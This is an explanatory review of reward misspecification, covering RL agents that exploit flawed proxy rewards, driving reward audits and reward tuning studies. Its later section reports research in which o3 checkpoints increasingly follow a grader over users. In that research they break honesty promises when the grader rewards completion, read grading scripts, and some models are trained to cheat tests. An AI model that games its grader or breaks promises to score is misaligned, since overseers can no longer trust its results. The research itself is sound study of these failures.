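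Whether a reward can be exploited also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions, some proxy built from limited information can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. A designer would still have to find that proxy and choose the right constraint.

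Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training leads a model to exploit a hackable reward. They study language models that earn a reward of 1 when an automatic checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% of answers, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Correct answers then fall from 45% to 42% of the total, even though the average reward has gone up. If the wrong share had risen only to 20%, correct answers would have increased to 48%. The balance between rising acceptance and the rising share of wrong answers can change during training, so a run that at first produces more correct answers may later produce fewer.

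Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, even a complete one. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The earlier safeguards have a similar limitation, since a designer can't work out r or θ from the proxy alone. In Moya and colleagues' setting, someone can get the missing information by auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct. They show that a correction based on these audits can make wrong accepted answers rarer and correct answers more common if it is strong enough to outweigh the checker's errors.

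## Controlled experiments on exploitation and agent capability

The theorems imply that nearly every proxy could mislead some learner, but they don't show which learners it will mislead. One way to find out is to train agents of different abilities on the same flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did the first systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored each agent by a true reward that wasn't used in training.

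### Nine flawed rewards

The agents worked in four simulations. In a traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that drive as people do. In an epidemic simulation based on data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the third simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

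Pan and colleagues sort the flaws in their proxy rewards into three kinds. A proxy can include the right aims but give them the wrong weights. It can use the wrong measure for an aim, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or it can have the wrong scope, such as measuring speed only around the point where cars merge.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
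|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
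| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The last column shows how the true reward changed as the researchers enlarged the agent's neural network by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation. It fell for five of the nine proxies, including one of the four with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error by how much harm they do. The distinction between wrong weights and wrong concepts is also unclear, since leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

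### The blocked on-ramp

In the clearest case, cars join a highway from an on-ramp and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Large networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, as Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic agent also did. This raised both the average speed and the average commuting time.

A made-up example shows how average speed and average commuting time can rise together. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and letting it in slows everyone from 20 to 18 metres per second. If the car merges, the average speed is 18. If it stays on the ramp, its speed counts as 0, but the average over all 21 cars is about 19. Suppose also that each trip is 900 metres long and the simulation lasts 300 seconds. With merging, every trip takes 50 seconds. Without it, 20 trips take 45 seconds each and one car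 is still waiting at the end, so the average is at least 57 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed by at most its share of the traffic, but its commuting time keeps growing while it waits.

Stopping on a ramp is a simple manoeuvre, so it is not obvious why it took a large network to find it. Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour in this task came from a small network with a single layer of four hidden units. Four units may be too few to represent the exploit, or training may just not have found it. If training was the obstacle, a better learning algorithm might produce the same exploit in a small network.

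The epidemic and insulin cases are less clear-cut. Larger networks imposed strict distancing earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because strict rules without visible infections may cause public unrest. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk further but used more insulin, which raised the expected cost of treatment. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the higher cost implies more than 4,200 extra units for every visit avoided.

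Many health officials would choose the earlier restrictions, and many doctors would choose the safer treatment. These two cases are good evidence that a stronger optimiser gives up more of whatever its reward leaves out. Calling the result bad requires accepting the researchers' choice of true reward, which is easier in the case of the blocked ramp.

### Finer control, better sensors and longer training

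A larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so Pan and colleagues varied three other things. They let the traffic agent choose its acceleration in finer steps, gave the epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population, and trained a Riverraid agent for longer.

The clearest result came from training agents for longer in Riverraid. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both returns rose at first, but then the true return fell while the proxy return kept rising, a pattern that Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically. The table lists this kind of flaw in Riverraid as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward. Longer training did lower it, so a proxy that is harmless when capability increases in one way may still cause harm when it increases in another.

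The other two results are harder to interpret. Finer control lowered the true reward and better testing lowered it slightly, but the proxy reward stayed about the same in both cases. These agents were therefore not giving up true reward to get more proxy reward, and may instead have learned different policies from among many that score similarly under the proxy.

Most of the flawed proxies would have looked reasonable beforehand. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true return for policies from early in training and for the policies with the highest proxy return. The correlation was lower for the highest-return policies but usually still high, and it was negative only for the on-ramp task with the speed proxy. The proxies most closely correlated with true return did not lead to exploitation, so checking the correlation has some value, but some proxies with a positive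 correlation led to exploitation anyway.

### Sudden drops and attempts to catch them

In four of the tasks, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. A designer extrapolating from several small networks would have expected the next size up to behave well.

A gradual change in the learner can have a sudden effect if two very different policies have similar returns. For the delivery robot with a halfway bonus of 1, delivering has a return of 5.95 and shuttling 5.54 at γ = 0.93. At γ = 0.94, delivering has a return of 6.51 and shuttling 6.71. Neither return changes much, but the best policy switches from delivering the parcel to never delivering it. Merging and staying on the ramp are alternatives of the same sort, with little in between.

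Since designers often can't measure the true reward, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without it. Their detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one, an acceptably behaved policy from a small or medium-sized network. A detector measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ at each step of a run, then takes either the average or the range of these differences. To test the detectors, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, leaving out ambiguous ones. The scores below are the chance that a detector rates a problematic policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

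| Task | Problematic policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed for commuting time | 7 of 23 | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector works in every environment, and the average difference is barely better than guessing on the blocked ramp. The range may do better on the epidemic because the policies differ mainly at the few moments when restrictions tighten, and averaging over the whole run would dilute those differences. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make only 21 pairs, so a score of 81% means the detector ordered 17 correctly.

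A designer would have to choose a detector without the labels that show which one works. The detector could also miss a policy like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin example, whose actions look nearly normal but can still put the patient in danger. Pan and colleagues suggest adding the detector to the training objective, but point out that it would then have to be hard to fool, because the agent would be optimising against it.

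### Graders for language models

Researchers have more recently studied a related question in language models. These models' reward often comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores each output, for example by running tests on code the model has written. A hand-written control reward is usually a formula applied to quantities such as speed, and an agent like the one in the traffic simulation has no information about who wrote the formula or why. A language model, however, was trained on text about graders, can reason about what one is likely to check, and can sometimes open the grading script. It might therefore learn particular loopholes and also learn to work out what the grader rewards in general.

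Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because serving the grader and serving the user usually lead to the same output, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then tends to write the quotation marks that its grader supposedly rewards, its beliefs about the grader outweigh its beliefs about the users.

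Giving the model both preferences was important because, when the documents in preliminary trials described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate an example. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

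They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader rose during the run on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

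One test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise, and multiplied the late version's by nearly 70. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either percentage alone, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and both made the early version break its promise less often than before.

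In the traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues put a real flaw in a reward and observed which agents exploited it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what a model believed about its grader, so their result shows how far the model would follow a flawed grader if it knew about the flaw. It doesn't show how often o3's actual graders were flawed. But a model like this may not have to find a flaw by accident. In the reward-seeking tests, versions of o3 looked for the grader or read its script in up to a third of attempts.

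Learning to exploit rewards may strengthen a model's tendency to act as it believes the grader favours. Højmark and colleagues also measured this tendency in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the model's belief about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and by 86 points in the versions trained to cheat.

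The trend in o3 may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence that o3 is unusual, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes a model more reward-seeking. The outcome could depend on how long or how varied the training is.

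### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. More varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model, hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose training is spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them is useful in a hundredth of the training. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 100, so all of the training can reinforce it, provided what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. In the toy model, greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. This trade-off is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold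 drop in the starting probability requires the variety to increase by a roughly constant factor.

If this is right, it complicates the common repair of adding training situations in which the exploit fails. That repair should work against a narrow trick, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader will also score well in the new situations. The argument has little bearing on an agent trained on one reward function in a single traffic simulator, because that agent has no way to represent a grader.

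### Whether greater capability always makes exploitation worse

It doesn't, and some of the best counter-examples come from Pan and colleagues themselves. In one of the Riverraid tasks, they rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's ordinary score as the true reward. This looks like a bad proxy, because shooting enemies earns points. But agents with larger networks flew better, survived much longer, and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their true reward went up. (Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

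Longer training can also remove a misbehaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using an equation inspired by population genetics to predict this for a language model. The prediction uses two measurements taken before reinforcement learning begins, how common the behaviour is and its selective advantage. The selective advantage is how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward is above or below that of the alternatives.

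In an equation of this type, a constant advantage adds the same amount to the behaviour's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in each equal stretch of training. If one stretch raises a behaviour from 0.01% of attempts to 1%, the next raises it to about 50% and a third to 99%. A misbehaviour could therefore seem almost absent for a long time and then quickly become common, without any sudden change in the learner. If the advantage is negative, the behaviour becomes rarer. The sign depends on the reward function, and more training continues the trend.

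After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same constant let them predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. If this works for other models, designers could save some reward tuning by comparing several rewards without training an agent on each. But the method only helps with behaviours that somebody has thought to measure and that occur often enough before training to be measurable, and the blocked ramp might have failed both conditions.

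These experiments are good evidence that greater capability can cause exploitation, because the researchers held the reward fixed and changed the learner. They can't establish how often this happens, because the researchers also chose the flaws. Five of the nine proxies were harmful, but that proportion may not hold for other proxies.

Pan and colleagues didn't test shaping in the on-ramp experiment, but potential-based shaping would not remove the exploit. If it made the speed proxy easier to learn from, it might even help a small network find the exploit that only the large networks found.

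## An audit of published reward functions for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 published papers on driving by reinforcement learning to find out how common flaws are in the rewards that researchers write for their own use. The 19 included every paper they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and they examined 10 closely. Much of this required correspondence with the researchers, because only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Knox and colleagues worked out by hand what return each reward function gives to good and bad driving, without training any agents.

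### Why driving is hard to score

Driving has many aims, and people disagree about how to weigh them. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents all have an interest in how a car drives, and the right balance may differ between regions. The aims are also measured in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it also uses police and court resources.

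Even a single aim can be hard to turn into a number. If a designer measures progress as the fraction of the route covered, a taxi service that drops every passenger off halfway averages 50%, the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather commute with the service that cancels. Rewarding only arrival would favor that service, but it would also treat a drop-off one street short of the destination as no better than one across town.

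Designers could avoid choosing weights by pricing every outcome in money. Governments already put prices on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggested this approach but knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent with it.

Much of a drive's value also depends on how it ends, which tempts designers to add hints about good driving along the way.

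### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
| 2. Preference order | A run that people agree is worse gets a higher return |
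| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward encourages |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task |

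### Hints mixed with aims

Knox and colleagues sum up the standard textbook advice on reward design as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly departed from this advice by using shaping rewards, four clearly didn't, and two were arguable. The shaping terms rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes. Each is sensible in most situations but wrong in some. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

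A term for fuel costs could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer does care about fuel, so with the right weights, any trade the agent makes between fuel and safety is one the designer would accept. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so an agent that gives up safety for it makes driving worse overall.

It isn't always clear whether a reward term is a hint or an aim. In one of the arguable papers, cars earned a reward for keeping to the right when the lane was free. Some US states require this, so whether the term counts as shaping depends on where the car is.

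Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the true reward or discussed policy invariance, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of the two, on a racing game, reported that its cars didn't take the best path partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

Mixing the true reward with shaping makes failures hard to diagnose. If a trained car often crashes, the algorithm may have failed to maximise the reward, or it may have maximised a reward that barely discourages crashes. Researchers could tell these apart by reporting the return along with the collision rate, but only three of the eight papers reported the return. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting the return both with and without shaping.

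### A crash compared with a parked car

A designer can check a reward's preference order by picking two runs that almost anyone would rank the same way and comparing their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers; in the tenth, a collision seemed impossible. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows six of the nine.

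| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward gives the car one point per metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip has already earned about 500 points. The collision penalty would have to be about that large for the crash to score lower than staying parked. According to Knox and colleagues, the penalty for wrecking the car completely was 0.00002 points. In the roundabout task, the collision penalty is 10 points, which a car at the ideal speed earns back in a fifth of a second. The town-driving reward heavily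 penalises a parked car for not moving at the desired speed.

These figures depend on speeds and trip lengths, some of which Knox and colleagues had to guess. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it wouldn't make the crash weigh more, because with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, as in several of these tasks, a penalty 30 seconds away is discounted to about 5% of its value.

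A more serious limitation is that a successful trip has the highest return in every row, so a perfect driver trained on any of these rewards would arrive safely whenever it could. The rewards that misrank the crash and the parked car are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but the misranking matters mainly when safe arrival isn't guaranteed, for example because the agent drives badly or something blocks the road.

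### How much risk a reward tolerates

Every real driver has some chance of crashing, so Knox and colleagues also worked out how large that chance must be before a reward favours staying parked. They look for the *indifference point*, the probability p of a successful trip at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful 10 km trip returns 100, a crash halfway returns −150 and a parked car gets 0. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when 100p − 150(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. The car then completes 1.5 trips for every crash (0.6/0.4), so it drives 15 km on completed trips and 5 km on the crashed one, or 20 km per crash. This reward correctly ranks the parked car above the crash, but driving still has a higher expected return than parking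 for any car that averages more than 20 km between crashes.

To accept only one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to require 99,999.5 successful trips for each crash. When a parked car gets 0, the number of successful trips needed to offset a crash is the loss from the crash divided by the gain from a success. With success still worth 100, the crash would have to return about −10 million.

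None of the published rewards came close to that. The intersection reward has an indifference point of about 0.83, or roughly five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this works out to 0.11 km per crash. The crowd-driving reward was the strictest of the nine, at about 25 successful trips or 1 km per crash. (The paper's appendix prints this reward's crash return as −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published result.)

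For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives between crashes, by combining the crash rate for that age group with the added risk from alcohol. The strictest of the nine reward functions would favour setting out over staying put even if the driver crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the racing game. Distance is also a harsh measure for a task that consists only of crossing an intersection, where crashes are more likely than on an open road, but one crash for every five successful crossings would be unacceptable at any intersection.

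Changing the time limit can also change how much risk a reward function encourages, even if the function itself stays the same. The intersection task subtracted 0.01 points for each fifth of a second, and the figures above assume a 20-second limit. The same paper used a 60-second limit when obstacles blocked the car's view. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the longer limit lowers the parked car's return from −1 to −3, and fewer than two successful crossings are then enough to offset a crash. With a limit of more than about 200 seconds, waiting would lower the return more than crashing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same danger on a blocked road, where a human would wait but an agent penalized for every moment of delay might drive into the obstacle.

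The indifference point shows how bad a driver could be before the reward favoured staying parked, but it doesn't measure how badly a trained agent will drive. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show how much the two can differ. They trained a driving policy that receives the reward's weights as an input, so they could change the collision penalty without retraining. Lowering the adjustable part of the penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised the at-fault collision rate only from 3.7% to 4.9%, in scenarios chosen for their heavy traffic interactions.

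Another part of the penalty, which depended on speed, remained. At the policy's average speed of about 9 metres per second, the total penalty fell from about 3.9 to 1.2. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, so if we ignore the smaller terms, the crash rate at the indifference point rose from about 20% to 45%. The car crashed far less often than either rate, probably because a crash also lost it the reward for arriving. A weak collision penalty is therefore poor evidence that a skilled agent will crash often, although it does little to prevent crashes by an unskilled one.

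### Whether a large penalty would keep the car parked

One objection to a crash return of −10 million is that the car might learn never to move. An agent that crashes on one trip in a thousand would lose nearly 10,000 points per trip on average, so it would score higher by staying parked. It might then never get the practice it needs to drive more safely.

There is some evidence that agents do this. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that rewards made only of penalties produced cars that hardly moved, and that a reward dominated by large safety penalties often produced overly cautious driving. The penalty-only rewards have a different flaw, however. The car gains nothing by arriving, so staying parked is the best policy and more training won't help. The objection to large crash penalties is that they lead the agent to give up before it learns to drive carefully, even though careful driving is the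 best policy under that reward.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping explicitly and rigorously. They also point out that a crash penalty low enough to get a beginner moving will be too low once the agent can drive. They would therefore set the true reward to reflect an acceptable level of risk, start training with a smaller crash penalty, and raise the penalty as the agent improves, so that by the end of training the agent is learning from the true reward alone.

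This is a good argument against building leniency into the true reward, but Knox and colleagues left it to others to show that agents can learn this way. Somebody would also have to tune how quickly the penalty rises. And when the agent got down to one crash in 100,000 trips, it would have few crashes to learn from.

### Loopholes and warning signs

If trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour, a designer can check whether the reward encourages it. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains the behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. For a cyclist circling its starting point, the designer would compare that ride with a similar one that didn't go in circles.

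Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of that kind in the driving papers, only milder ones, such as the racing car that kept to the middle of the track. They suggest that designers had already found and removed the catastrophic loopholes during tuning. If so, published rewards will look less exploitable than first drafts. Some loopholes still get through. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned to drive on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. The work was a step towards using them on the city's real roads. The policies exploited their reward at the stop lines of traffic lights and also ignored stop signs.

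Two of the warning signs are leaving out an outcome that matters and counting the same outcome twice. For instance, a reward for progress that leaves out passenger comfort may produce violent acceleration, and a reward with separate terms for collisions and repair costs penalizes the same damage twice.

All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned a weighted sum of terms by trial and error. Knox and colleagues worry that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, even though designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward. Such tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used for tuning. Booth and colleagues later tested some of these concerns in experiments.

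Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune a shaping reward if they keep it separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of the method for solving the task. They may also change the true reward if they learn something about what they want by watching an agent. For example, a designer who sees a car brake late and frighten its passengers might realise that comfort matters.

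### Whether practice has changed

The ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely date from 2017 to 2020, and later reviews describe much the same habits. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most driving rewards were still sums of terms, often with hand-tuned weights or no weights. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and many rewards left out comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating a reward function, the eight checks, and considered them hard to apply by hand, especially the search for loopholes in something as complex as driving.

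In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA. Collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre were among the most common reward terms. The review also cites 11 papers that end a run if the car stays still for too long, which keeps it from spending the whole run parked.

Researchers now know more about the risks of shaping, but they still use it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) repeat Knox and colleagues' warning and add that a car rewarded for both safety and lane-keeping may end up just following slow traffic. They still conclude that shaping works well enough to use until something better comes along. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical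 shaped reward, which adds up terms for progress, speed, distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty.

Collision penalties also remain small. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried to fix some of the flaws Knox and colleagues had identified. They removed the penalty for running out of time, so that cars could wait at an intersection without being penalised, and added a penalty for risky driving before a collision. Their reward function reduced collisions by an average of 21% compared with others. But the penalty for a crash was still between 0.5 and 1, depending on speed, while the reward for a well-positioned arrival was 1.

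A rough version of the indifference calculation shows how lenient recent rewards are. It assigns a parked car a reward of 0 and counts only the rewards for arriving and crashing.

| Reward | Arrival | Crash | Arrivals needed to offset one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), crash at full speed | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), crash with another vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.4 |
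| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple reward, crash at 10 m/s | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The smaller terms would change these figures, but the designer in the earlier example needed a ratio of about 100,000.

A reward function isn't always the only thing keeping a car safe, however. Li and colleagues describe systems that put a separate limit on safety costs during training, or that block unsafe actions before the car takes them. Such a car could be much safer than its reward function alone would make it. Most of the audited rewards also come from research in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody and researchers often judge the result by its success and collision rates. The designers may never have meant the collision penalty to show how much risk they considered acceptable, and their rewards are weak evidence about the rewards companies use for cars on public roads.

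Some researchers have started to use fewer terms. Li and colleagues point to recent work that bases the reward mainly on completing the route. Distelzweig and colleagues use only three terms, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and say this reward needs almost no tuning. The resulting policy ignores comfort and lane position, so they combine it with a planner that scores possible manoeuvres on both while the car is driving.

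## How experts tune rewards, and what the tuning produces

The published driving rewards show the result of tuning but not the process. Booth and colleagues studied how people tune rewards. They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, as the driving researchers had. They then ran computer experiments to find out how much a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm, and watched 30 people design a reward for a small grid world.

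### The Hungry Thirsty task

The grid world, called Hungry Thirsty, has food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

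A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each condition the agent can be in.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Fed | c | d |

The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can hint that drinking is useful by setting b higher than a, which rewards the agent for quenching its thirst even while it is hungry.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

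A model overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data. Booth and colleagues extend the idea to rewards. A reward overfits a particular algorithm and its settings if it leads to a better task metric than some alternative reward there, but a worse task metric than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

To look for this, they generated 5,196 reward functions by choosing each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out some obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how much each new experience changes the estimates), trained again, and compared the rewards' rankings by task metric.

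They also compared Q-learning with DDQN, PPO and A2C, three algorithms that use neural networks. Training these is much slower, so the comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the observation study. Under each reward, the best policy was the right one in at least the easier layouts. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

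| Comparison | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 54% of the time, little better than chance.

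In the most extreme case, agents trained on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] spent a total of 232,055 steps fed with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over 5,000 training runs, that is about 46 steps per run with DDQN and almost none with A2C. Luck probably exaggerated this gap, because the researchers chose this reward for its large difference. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps, still a ninefold difference.

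Noise could also account for some of the low correlations, because each reward's average comes from only ten agents, and noise pulls any rank correlation towards zero. Comparing two batches of agents trained with identical settings would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Noise can't explain all of it, because over 1,000 repetitions with Q-learning, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 47 fed steps per run with γ = 0.8 and 6 with γ = 0.99.

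The comparisons between discount factors also mix two problems, since a reward can fail because it is hard to learn from or because its best policy is wrong. Changing γ can change which policy is best under a reward, as it did for the delivery robot, and many of the 5,196 rewards probably had the wrong best policy under at least one setting. The comparisons between algorithms are better evidence that a reward whose best policy is the intended one can work for one learner and not another.

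Hints were often unnecessary here. PPO and A2C did best with the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. The best reward for Q-learning with γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the same metric scaled down and shifted, so it ranks policies the same way in runs of fixed length. But with γ = 0.5, the best reward was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which gives a higher reward for being fed and not thirsty than for being fed and thirsty.

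Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This is close to the driving audit's advice to keep the true reward separate from any shaping.

### Thirty people and a small grid

The 30 participants in the observation study came from four US research universities. They were 17 PhD students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. All had experience with reinforcement learning from research or an in-depth course. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the others a four-by-four grid.

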